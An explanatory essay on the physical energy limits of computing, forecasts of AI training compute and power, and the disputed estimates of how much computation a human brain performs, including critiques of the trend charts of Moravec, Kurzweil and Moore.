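Unlike prices, energy use has a lower limit set by physics. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

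Ordinary chips erase bits all the time. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives the example of an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. When it outputs 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, and the gate keeps no record of which.

Nvidia's H100 does up to 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule on 16-bit numbers, so each operation uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 250 million times the Landauer minimum for one bit. Most of that gap can't be closed, because one multiplication switches many transistors, and heat would randomly flip a transistor that used only the minimum. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the practical minimum for reliable logic at around 100 kT per switch, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, although neural networks tolerate errors and might need less.

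Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the limit by adding up the energy used in each part of a computation. They assumed 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch and 30 to 3,000 switches per 4-bit operation, then added leakage and the energy needed to charge the wires. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, about 200 times better than the chips of 2023. That is 7.6 doublings, so if each takes two to three years, CMOS would reach the limit between the late 2030s and the mid-2040s. They aimed only to get within a factor of ten, which could move that date by seven to ten years either way.

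*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) puts the CMOS floor much closer to current hardware, at about 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. It cites Ho and colleagues for this figure, but the ceiling just described works out at 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules for a 4-bit operation, nearly 500 times lower. The 10⁻¹³ figure also looks wrong for low-precision work. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) lists Nvidia's newest chip, the R200, at about 2.5 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules each. That is a manufacturer's peak figure and counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips, but even at half that rate, the energy per operation would be below the supposed floor.

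Earlier forecasts extended Koomey's original trend to the Landauer limit. Sandberg's essay *Energetics of the brain and AI* estimated that the limit would be reached in 2048, and Zhang's *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (2022) estimated about 2050. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* gave a range of 15 to 60 years from 2016, depending largely on how many bits one computation discards. The slower recent pace makes these dates later. Zhang reports that Koomey thinks only human cleverness, not the Landauer limit, restricts the trend.

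For computers that erase bits, though, the trend has to slow before it gets there. The known way around the limit is reversible computing, in which a circuit keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs and recovers most of its electrical energy instead of turning it into heat. That would require a very different kind of chip, and Sandberg points out that even a reversible computer must erase bits when it corrects errors.

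### Energy as a measure of complexity

In 1964, the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilizations by how much power they use. In Sharma's round numbers, a Type I civilization uses 10¹⁶ watts, about as much as its planet receives from its star. Type II uses 10²⁶ watts, the output of a star, and Type III uses 10³⁷ watts, the output of a galaxy. Carl Sagan later made the scale continuous with the formula K = (log₁₀ P − 6)/10, where P is power in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which gives K = 0.73.

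Kardashev wanted to know which civilizations astronomers might detect from a distance. Total power is a sensible measure for that purpose but a poor measure of thinking. Katti and colleagues note that the energy needed for one computation has fallen by more than 12 orders of magnitude since ENIAC, and Sagan's formula does not include this gain. Yet a tenfold rise in energy use adds 0.1 to K even if all the extra energy goes to heating. Vidal's *The Beginning and the End* (2013) pairs Kardashev's scale with the Barrow scale, which ranks civilizations by how small an object they can manipulate and would therefore give far more weight to chipmaking.

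The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson instead uses energy rate density, the power that flows through each kilogram of a system. He suggests that it tracks complexity and has risen over cosmic history, and that in current technology it may grow about as fast as Moore's law. A brain that uses 20 watts and weighs 1.4 kilograms has an energy rate density of about 14 watts per kilogram, far above the Sun's figure of about 0.0002. But a kitchen microwave that draws 1,000 watts and weighs 15 kilograms has a higher figure than the brain, about 67. If engineers redesign a chip to do the same work on half the power at the same weight, its energy rate density halves, even though the chip has improved by Koomey's measure.

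Close to the physical limits, energy rate density could also rise while total computing power falls. In a simple model by Sandberg, a spherical computer can shed only a limited amount of heat through each square meter of its surface, so its radius must shrink in inverse proportion to its energy rate density. Doubling the density therefore cuts the computer's volume to an eighth and, if it already computes at the Landauer limit, its total computing power to a quarter.

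### Compute as energy times efficiency

Sharma's paper combines the quantities in one identity:

C = f × P × η

C is the number of operations per second, P is a civilization's total power, f is the fraction it devotes to computing, and η (eta) is the number of operations per joule. Sharma sets η at 10¹², well below the peak figures, to allow for data movement, cooling and idle time. If humanity used all its power for computing, C would be 2 × 10²⁵ operations per second, equivalent to two billion brains at 10¹⁶ each. But data centers used only about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, roughly 0.24% of the world's energy, and AI accounted for perhaps 5% to 30% of their computing. Sharma concludes that the physical supply of energy does not currently limit machine cognition.

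The identity is true by definition, so it cannot predict anything, but it can show a forecast's assumptions. Sharma extends the training compute of frontier models from 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 to 2035 at three growth rates. The table divides this growth using Sharma's assumption that the energy for one training run rises by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

| Growth per year | Growth by 2035 | Efficiency gain needed | Doubling time of efficiency |
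|---|---|---|---|
| 3.51 times | 80,000 times | 80 to 800 times | 1.4 to 0.9 years |
| 4.2 times | 400,000 times | 400 to 4,000 times | 1.0 to 0.75 years |
| 10 times | 1 billion times | 1 to 10 million times | 5.4 to 4.6 months |

Even the slowest scenario requires efficiency to double faster than it did in Koomey's original data, and about twice as fast as it does in AI chips now. Efficiency rises 21-fold in nine years if it grows 40% a year, and tenfold if it doubles every 2.7 years. Energy would then have to increase by a factor of roughly 4,000 to 8,000. Sharma puts the efficiency gain in this scenario at tenfold in one place and a hundredfold in another, but only the tenfold figure fits the measured trend.

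The faster scenarios also reach the limit on energy efficiency. At the top of its range, the 4.2-fold scenario needs 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule in sustained use, nearly the most that Ho and colleagues think CMOS could reach. Sharma treats the tenfold scenario as a stress test and accepts that it approaches the thermodynamic limit.

Could energy make up the difference? Sharma says a 100- to 1,000-fold rise in energy is consistent with the International Energy Agency's base case, but in that forecast data-center electricity use grows only from 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 945 in 2030. A single training run's energy use can grow faster than the total by taking a larger share of it. Sharma estimates that a 2026 run uses 83 gigawatt-hours. A thousand times that is 9% of the agency's 2030 figure for all data centers, and 4,000 times is more than a third.

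*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year, which is faster growth than the agency forecasts. Nine more doublings would multiply power by 512. With a 21-fold gain in efficiency, compute would then grow about 10,600-fold by 2035, an eighth of what the slowest scenario requires. Longer training runs accounted for part of the past growth in compute, but developers have reasons not to keep lengthening them.

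Nine more doublings would also be hard to achieve. Ostrovsky notes that, on current trends, a frontier run could need 10 gigawatts by 2030. That is more than the largest US power plant can generate, so a developer might have to link several sites. Five further doublings would bring one run to 320 gigawatts in 2035, compared with an average of 120 gigawatts for all of US industry in 2025.

Electricity supply looks less restrictive up to 2030. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the world's AI data centers at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and finds that the record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Ostrovsky writes that US AI data centers could reach 100 gigawatts by 2030 and thinks the country will probably manage it. Electricity is cheap compared with the chips, so a company that can afford the chips can usually pay for generators. xAI used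 gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt site online in 122 days. The existing grid could free 76 gigawatts if data centers partly shut down at peak times, giving up 0.25% of their annual consumption, but operators have yet to solve the technical problems.

Cutting the power a data center uses for anything other than chips offers a smaller gain. Chips take about 40% of the power, so eliminating every other use would multiply computing per joule by 2.5, and that gain could be made only once. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, adds that the biggest saving of the 2010s, moving work from inefficient company servers to large cloud facilities, has already happened.

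If energy per run grows 100-fold by 2035 and efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, training compute would rise about 2,100-fold. That is 2.3-fold a year, less than half the recent rate.

### An AI chip and a 20-watt brain

Whether a chip is less energy-efficient than the brain, and by how much, depends on how many operations per second the brain is estimated to perform. The brain's 20 watts, often cited as proof that machines have far to go, is therefore not enough to settle the question. Published estimates span at least 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, for reasons the next section explains. Dividing by 20 watts gives between 5 × 10¹¹ and 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule.

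| Brain estimate, operations per second | Operations per joule | H100, 16-bit numbers | R200, 4-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ | 3 times ahead | 50 times ahead |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | 36 times behind | 2 times behind |
| 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 3,600 times behind | 200 times behind |

Sharma states that the brain is still 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude more energy-efficient than hardware and that a decade of progress has not changed the ranking. This holds for the sustained efficiency Sharma assumes and for brain estimates of 10¹⁵ operations per second and above. With Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴, an R200 at its peak is already five times as efficient as the brain.

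The answer also depends on which energy one counts. By Katti and colleagues' figures, the gray matter of the cortex uses about 3 of the brain's 17 to 20 watts. Communication between neurons takes more than half of this, and computation only about 0.05 watts. Counting only those 0.05 watts makes the brain 400 times more efficient than counting all 20, while including the energy used by the whole data center makes a chip 2.5 times less efficient. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) argues that such comparisons are meaningful only if the system boundary and the method of counting energy are explicit.

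Some engineers try to close the gap by copying the brain's design, with memory close to the circuits that compute and signals sent only when needed. Intel's Loihi 2, one of the most advanced of these neuromorphic chips, does about 15 trillion operations per joule, compared with 5.65 trillion for an H100 on 8-bit numbers. So far the gain is less than threefold, and Katti and colleagues say these chips are still hard to program and train.

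### Useful work per watt

In *Intelligence Per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure correct answers instead of operations. They divided a model's average accuracy over a set of tasks by the average power it drew while answering. They found that small models running on a user's own machine could correctly answer 88.7% of single-turn chat and reasoning questions.

According to the data company Snorkel AI, the study covered a million real queries, more than 20 models and eight kinds of chip, and found a 5.3-fold gain in accuracy per watt from 2023 to 2025. That is a doubling about every ten months. Chips improving at 40% a year would account for a factor of two over that period, so much of the gain probably came from better models, which charts of operations per joule don't capture.

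The ratio has serious faults as a measure of intelligence. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so most of any long-run growth must come from lower power. A model that is right 90% of the time at 100 watts scores 0.9, while one that is right 60% of the time at 50 watts scores 1.2, though few people would call the second model more intelligent. The formula also uses power, not energy, so a model that takes ten times as long to answer at the same wattage scores no lower. *Intelligence Per Watt* (Hazy Research, 2025), the Stanford group's own account, acknowledges that accuracy is an imperfect proxy.

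*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) gives a formal version, power divided by intelligence, and derives a Landauer-type lower bound on that ratio. Once hardware wastes no energy, only better algorithms can lower the ratio further. Applying the ratio requires a numerical measure of intelligence.

Counting operations can mislead even when the software stays the same. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Epoch AI's index of agent capacity includes memory and communication between chips, which a count of operations leaves out.

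### Do energy costs rule out a singularity?

The physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that energy requirements at least put thinking machines far off. He estimated that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, a trillion times the 10 watts he allowed for the brain. Closing that gap would take 40 doublings of efficiency, or 120 years at his assumed rate of one doubling every three years.

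Sandberg replies that 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, far more than most estimates for the brain, if each operation used 25 billionths of a joule, the average for computers at the time. H100s working at their peak would need only about 290 megawatts to reach that rate, a sixth of the capacity of a site that Meta expects to open by early 2028. Sandberg also rejects the assumption that a machine needs as much energy as a person for the same mental task. A computer can add up a thousand numbers, which takes a person an hour, using almost no energy.

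Another argument is that machines can reach human-level intelligence but will stall soon afterward. If every few points of extra intelligence required ten times as much power, exponential growth in power would produce only steady gains, which would end when no more power was available. This follows if the assumption is right, but the assumption holds software and hardware efficiency fixed, and both have been improving. The argument also doesn't show that the stopping point would be near human ability.

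A machine can also use far more energy than a brain and still be cheaper than a worker. Suppose a program could do a person's job with 10¹⁶ operations per second, one estimate of the brain's computing speed. About ten H100s could run it at their peak speed, which real programs seldom reach. The chips would draw 7 kilowatts and the whole installation perhaps 18, about 900 times what the brain uses. At 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $3 an hour. At Epoch AI's price of $34,000 each, spread over four years of constant use, the chips would add another $10 an hour.

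So a machine 900 times less efficient than a brain could compete with many workers in rich countries, and most of its cost would be hardware. But with a brain estimate of 10¹⁷, the total on the same chips is about $130 an hour, and only well-paid experts earn more than that.

Training is even less efficient. A 20-watt brain uses 3,500 kilowatt-hours in twenty years, and the training run in Sharma's example uses about 24,000 times as much. But developers use that energy only once, as Moravec expected, because they can copy the trained model. The comparison also favors the human, because it leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain.

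Energy limits rule out a singularity in the strict sense. Sandberg calculated that if world energy use kept doubling every 45 years, it would equal all the sunlight reaching Earth in about 300 years and the Sun's entire output in about 900. These limits still allow rapid but finite growth. If AI went from 30 gigawatts to a tenth of humanity's present energy use, and chips improved 200-fold to the ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimate, the world's AI computing power could grow about 13,000 times. AI chip sales, measured in computing power, have recently grown 2.5 times a year. If the world's AI computing power grew at that rate, it would reach the 13,000-fold limit in a little over ten years.

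## How much computing is a human brain worth?

Every date Moravec and Kurzweil read off the curve depends on where they place the brain on it. Nobody can measure that position directly, because a brain does not execute instructions and neuroscientists disagree about which of its physical processes count as computation. Researchers instead estimate how fast a computer would have to be to do what the brain does. Some scale up from a part of the nervous system that engineers can already imitate, and others count the signals that pass between neurons. A few calculate the most computing the brain's energy supply could support.

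### Scaling up from the retina

By 1998 Moravec could draw on thirty years of robot vision to judge what a given computer speed could do. At 1 MIPS a program could follow a white line, at 100 MIPS it could follow a road, and 1,000 MIPS seemed enough for a coarse three-dimensional sense of the surroundings. To relate these speeds to nerve tissue he chose the retina, the thin layer at the back of the eye, because biologists understand its function unusually well. The calculation, which Moravec (1998) set out in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, has four steps:

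1. About a million nerve fibers leave the retina. Each reports differences in brightness, across space or over time, in one patch of the image, so each image yields a million detections of edges or motion.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, or 100 million for the whole image.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second, which would take a computer a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
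4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimeters, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Working programs support the first three steps. The fourth assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimeter as the retina, and scaling by something other than volume changes the result a great deal. Moravec gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, only 1,000 times as many, so scaling by neuron count would put the brain at 10¹² instructions per second, a hundredth of his figure. He had used neuron count in the 1980s and got 10¹³. He later explained that he switched to volume because the brain's neurons tend to be much larger than the retina's.

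That is a sensible reason, since a large neuron probably does more than a small one, but neither rule comes from a theory of what neurons compute. The cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement, has three quarters of the brain's neurons in a tenth of the brain's volume, according to *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a blogger's review of Kurzweil's latest book. It therefore accounts for most of the brain's computing under one rule and very little under the other.

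The nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle made a similar calculation in *Brain limits*. He put the retina at 10¹⁰ additions per second, ten times Moravec's figure, and the brain at 100 to 10,000 times the retina, based on neuron count. Merkle noted that the result, 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations per second, agrees well with Moravec's, but the range spans a factor of 100, so many other estimates would agree with it too.

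Moravec's figure works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He accepted that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses per second. His estimate was for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, without simulating each cell.

### Counting signals between neurons

Kurzweil gave two figures in 2005. For forecasting he used 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate of what it would take to reproduce the function of every brain region. A simulation that captures the behavior of every neuron and connection would need far more, and in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* he obtained that figure by multiplication:

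10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections per neuron × 10² signals per connection per second × 10³ calculations per signal = 10¹⁹ calculations per second

The first three factors multiply to 10¹⁶. The detailed simulation needs a thousand times as much computing because it performs a thousand calculations for each signal instead of one.

The third factor, the rate at which neurons fire, is open to dispute. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* assumes that the average neuron fires only 0.1 to 2 times a second. At those rates, with the other factors unchanged, Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁹ falls to between 10¹⁶ and 2 × 10¹⁷.

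AI Impacts wanted to measure the brain's communication instead of its arithmetic. In large computers, moving data often takes more resources than calculating with it, and the brain also spends much of its energy on sending signals. Signals are also easier to count than operations, because nobody knows in detail how the brain represents its calculations. The unit is traversed edges per second (TEPS), from a benchmark that scores a supercomputer by how many links it follows each second while searching a huge random network.

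A brain can't run the benchmark, so AI Impacts estimated its score by treating synapses, the junctions between neurons, as the links. It multiplied 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1 to 2 signals per second and got 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ traversed edges per second (TEPS). The record holder in November 2014, a supercomputer called Sequoia, reached 0.23 × 10¹⁴ TEPS, near the bottom of that range. At the prices of the time, matching the brain would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. AI Impacts guessed that the cost would fall below $100 an hour in 7 to 14 years.

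The benchmark only loosely resembles a brain. Each point in its network has about 32 links, while a neuron has several thousand, and the count leaves out whatever happens inside a neuron. The result relies on the same kinds of input as Kurzweil's multiplication, synapse counts and firing rates, so an error in either input would affect both estimates, though AI Impacts regards its result as a fairly independent check on estimates of the brain's arithmetic. If modeling one signal at one synapse takes between 1 and 100 FLOP, AI Impacts' figures imply 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

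### Carlsmith's range

That is close to the range in the most thorough review of the question, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He found it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is enough to model the brain's mechanisms in the detail needed to match its performance. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ below 10%.

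These figures are amounts of computing that would be enough, given the right software, not the minimum needed. A program that works differently from the brain might need much less. Carlsmith also found it easier to argue that a given amount is enough than that it is necessary.

He put less weight on estimates scaled up from the retina or the visual cortex. The amount of computing needed to imitate the retina fully is uncertain, and the rest of the brain may work differently. Some neural-network models of retinal cells suggest figures above his main range, but he considered these models even weaker evidence.

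The brain's energy use puts a rough ceiling on the computing needed to match it. At body temperature, the Landauer limit allows a 20-watt brain to erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If one FLOP is enough to reproduce whatever each erasure accomplishes, 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s is enough to match the whole brain. Carlsmith did not consider this argument airtight, though several experts were quite confident in arguments like it.

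Much of the disagreement among experts comes from where they start. Some start with simple neuron models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail matters, while others start with the full biology of the cell and ask for evidence that any of it can be left out. The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2015) is closer to the second group. He objected that Kurzweil hadn't updated his neuroscience since 2005, and that discoveries from the previous two years had raised estimates of the brain's computing power by many orders of magnitude. For example, the brain's connections process signals as well as carry them, and neurons learn even when they don't fire.

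Such findings mean that a faithful simulation would need more computation. But a computer may not need to copy these processes to do the same tasks, because a cell might use elaborate chemistry to produce a result that a short program can also produce. Neuroscientists often cannot tell which details matter, since they do not know what most brain circuits do. Carlsmith cites a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor, the 6502. They could observe and alter every part of it, yet the methods did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information.

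### Fifty years of revisions

Moravec made his 1974 estimate by comparing switching in the brain and in computer circuits. Four years later, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he derived the same millionfold gap between computers and brains in two ways. Kurzweil started much higher, at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, in his early-1990s essay *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*. That is 200 calculations per second for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ connections.

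| Date | Source | Operations per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Moravec | 10¹² | Switching operations in the brain |
| Mid-1980s | Moravec | 10¹³ | Retina, scaled by neuron count |
| Early 1990s | Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Signals at every connection |
| 1998 | Moravec | 10¹⁴ | Retina, scaled by volume |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | Function of every brain region |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | 10¹⁹ | Every neuron and connection |
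| 2020 | Carlsmith | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | Review of several methods |
| 2024 | Kurzweil, according to *Will our children become cyborgs?* | 10¹⁴ | Not given in the review |

Moravec's estimate rose a hundredfold over the years and Kurzweil's fell by about as much, bringing them to the same number. Moravec's rose because he changed his scaling rule, and the review that reports Kurzweil's new figure gives no reason for the change. Their agreement would be more reassuring if it had come from a new measurement.

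The timing of Kurzweil's revision matters because he had predicted that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his earlier estimate for one human brain, in about 2023. In an interview with Science Friday, he put the latest point on his chart at 135 billion calculations per second for a dollar, or 1.35 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. That is one seventy-fourth of a brain by the old estimate and slightly more than one brain by the new one, so the prediction came true on time only after Kurzweil had lowered his estimate by a factor of 100.

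The lower figure may still be better. It lies within Carlsmith's range, and the old figure was above the 10¹⁵ he thought was probably enough. But a forecaster who changes the target after seeing the hardware can't count the result as a successful prediction.

The hardware figure is also uncertain. David Honigmann's review in the Spectator gives about 48 billion computations per second for a dollar. At that rate, $1,000 buys about half the computing power of a brain, even by the new estimate. The blogger points out that the last two machines on Kurzweil's chart are Google chips that customers can rent but not buy, so Kurzweil had to convert a rental price into a purchase price.

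### How far the uncertainty moves the date

The top of Carlsmith's range is 10,000 times the bottom, or 13.3 doublings. If price-performance doubles every year, as Kurzweil's early forecasts assumed, a fixed budget will buy the top of the range about 13 years after it buys the bottom. If price-performance grows 49% a year, as Epoch AI recently measured, the gap is about 23 years, because 1.49^23 is about 10,000.

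The next table starts from Kurzweil's figure of 1.35 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000 in 2023 and gives the year when the same sum would buy computing power equal to one human brain's.

| Brain estimate, operations per second | Doubling every year | Growth of 49% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ or 10¹⁴ | Already reached | Already reached |
| 10¹⁵ | 2026 | 2028 |
| 10¹⁶ | 2029 | 2034 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2033 | 2040 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2039 | 2051 |
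| 10²¹ | 2046 | 2063 |

The critic Filip Piekniewski writes in *Singularity missed* that defenders of the chart usually say the brain labels might shift along the curve by a year or two. The plausible range is far wider, at 13 to 23 years.

Estimates of the brain's computing power matter less than they once did, because raw speed is no longer hard for a large company to buy. At Kurzweil's price, $1 million bought 1.35 × 10¹⁷ operations per second in 2023, more than the top of Carlsmith's range. For such a company, the brain estimate now mainly affects what it would cost to run a machine as capable as a person.

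### Can a single number describe a brain?

Piekniewski's deeper complaint is that people rarely ask whether brains belong on the computing chart at all. One test case is the small worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and roughly 10,000 synapses. If each synapse counts as 100 operations per second, the total is about a million operations per second, similar to the speed of the computers AI researchers had in the 1960s. Biologists have had a map of the worm's connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

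A lack of computing power can hardly explain the failure. Even if the worm needed 100 million times as much computing as this estimate, a single graphics processor from 2020 could have supplied it. A defender can fairly reply that copying one particular animal is harder than building a machine of equal ability. But the example rules out the idea that enough operations and a wiring diagram will produce the behavior.

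Software and hardware can substitute for each other, and AI Impacts has drawn curves connecting the combinations that perform equally well. On that view, the brain estimate is one point on a curve, the hardware needed if software is about as efficient as the brain's. Kurzweil accepts that software is a separate problem, and said in Edge's *The Singularity* that most observers agreed the hardware would arrive but that the software was more controversial.

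Simulating a brain takes memory as well as speed. Carlsmith reports that when Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of all the synapses, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Estimates of the brain's memory also vary. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes, while the review of Kurzweil's book gives his 2005 figure as 10¹³ bits, a little over one terabyte.

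A brain also learns while it works, whereas developers train a model before running it. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times more. Multiplying the brain's speed by the time spent learning gives a training figure for a person. Over thirty years, or about 10⁹ seconds, Carlsmith's range becomes 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than the top of that range.

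Even these totals cover different kinds of learning, so equal totals would not mean equal experience. By the age of thirty a person has heard, read and thought perhaps three billion words, while by 2022 developers were training language models on around a trillion words and word fragments. The person has also learned from a vast amount of sight, sound and touch that a text model never gets, and inherits a brain that evolution shaped.

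Ranking animals by the size of their nervous systems also doesn't reliably rank them by intelligence. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but most are in the cerebellum, where many cells have only a handful of connections. Its cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, has only a third as many neurons as ours. That difference might explain why people are more capable than elephants, but it can't explain why they are more capable than long-finned pilot whales, which have more than twice as many cortical neurons as people and may have more synapses in total. Ranking people above pilot whales requires considering more than operations per second.

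### The case for comparing brains and machines

Deep Blue's narrow win over Kasparov gave Moravec an independent check on his estimate. The machine's specialized chips processed chess moves as fast as a 3 million MIPS general-purpose computer would, which is one thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought a brain that evolved for other purposes could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of its power to chess, so the match and the retina calculation seemed to support the same number.

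The check is valuable because it starts from a whole task that a person and a machine had both performed at the same level. But nobody has measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess. If its efficiency was one third, the same reasoning gives 10¹³ operations per second for the brain, and if it was one three-thousandth, it gives 10¹⁶. The estimate also depends on Deep Blue's program, because a better program could have played as well with fewer operations, which would have lowered the estimate.

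In 2022 Jacob Cannell offered a broader comparison that also deals with the difference between running a mind and training one. He proposed that ability depends on the total computing spent on learning, provided that the system has a flexible design, an efficient way of learning and enough memory and data. For an animal he multiplied its synapses by 100 operations per second and by the time it takes to mature. A honeybee has about 10⁹ synapses and matures in about 10⁶ seconds, which gives 10¹⁷ operations. Here are some of his other figures:

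| Brain or network | Operations spent on learning |
|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 10¹¹ |
| Honeybee | 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet, image recognition | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Lizard | 10¹⁹ |
| AlphaGo, the board game Go | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| GPT-3, language | 3 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla, language | 6 × 10²³ |
| Language areas of the human brain | 10²⁴ |
| Whole human brain, by age 30 | 10²⁵ |

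The list has some successes. Ravens have fewer than twice as many neurons as cats but take about five times as long to mature, and their higher total fits their use of tools. Language models became fluent at about the amount of computing that Cannell assigned to the brain's language areas. He also cited brain-imaging studies in which those areas and language models represented words in similar ways. If the human brain is an enlarged primate brain, as he argued, its advantage over other animals could come mostly from size, a long childhood and a culture that passes knowledge on. He explained the pilot whale the same way, saying that it matures faster than a person and has less to learn from in the open ocean.

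However, these extra explanations make the rule hard to refute. AlexNet used more computing than a honeybee but could only label pictures, while a bee can fly, navigate and find food. Cannell answered that general ability takes more computing than a narrow skill. That is reasonable, but it means that total computing does not determine what a system can do. In an extreme case from his own table, the computers that secured the Ethereum cryptocurrency did the equivalent of 5 × 10²⁸ operations and learned nothing, because their program solved arbitrary puzzles. The rule therefore depends heavily on its proviso about design and learning methods, which brings back the software problem.

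The point at which machines overtake brains also depends on how one counts inactive synapses. Cannell noted that synapses can carry about 100 signals a second but average only about one. He used the higher rate because ordinary chips perform an operation for every connection, active or not. At the average rate, a person's total by age thirty falls to about 2 × 10²³, less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Applying the same correction to every animal lowers them all by a factor of 100 relative to the machines but doesn't change their order.

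## How can a choice of data or formula produce the trend?

Anyone who draws a computing curve has to choose which machines to plot, how to compare a relay with a graphics chip, which years to include, which formula to fit and how to scale the axes. Careful people choose differently, and some of the differences move the forecast date by decades.

### Which machines count

Moore's law is the best-documented example. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Ilkka Tuomi argued that chips had never followed it. In 1965 Gordon Moore counted the components on whichever chip had the lowest manufacturing cost per component, and forecast 65,000 of them by 1975. In 1975 he switched to the most complex chip available. His example was a 16,384-bit memory chip, which by Tuomi's account he treated as having about 64,000 components, close to the forecast. Intel sold that chip for only a few months.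 Intel's 8080 processor, which started the personal computer boom at about the same time, had 4,500 transistors. A chart could therefore use either figure for 1975, a 14-fold difference.

Tuomi plotted every Intel processor up to the Pentium III instead of a selected few. The number of transistors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 family appeared, and every 54 months across the Pentium generations. The count then jumped because Intel began putting memory on the processor chip. A Celeron released in June 1998 had 7.5 million transistors, and a version released a couple of months later had 19 million, with memory accounting for the difference.

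A chartmaker can also choose how to date a chip. Memory chips holding 16 kilobits were on sale in 1976, but Tuomi's shipping figures would justify placing them in 1983. If chips double every two years, a seven-year difference amounts to a factor of 11. Most charts of Moore's law do not specify how they date each chip, and a chartmaker who can choose the dates can easily make the points line up.

Still, Tuomi's data roughly fit an average doubling every two years, the pace Moore proposed in 1975. Intel's first processor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. Doubling every two years would have given 52 million, while doubling every 18 months, the version that economists and politicians usually quoted, would have given 1.5 billion. The data are strong evidence against the 18-month version and against steady progress.

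### Which measure to carry across the decades

More transistors do not mean proportionally more computing. In the first decade of Intel's processors, the number of transistors doubled every 22 months, but speed in MIPS (millions of instructions per second) grew only about tenfold, doubling roughly every three years. MIPS is also an imperfect measure, because one instruction may handle a single bit or many. Clock speed is imperfect too, because an early personal computer's processor took 12 ticks to carry out an instruction, while processors in 2002 could carry out three or more in one tick.

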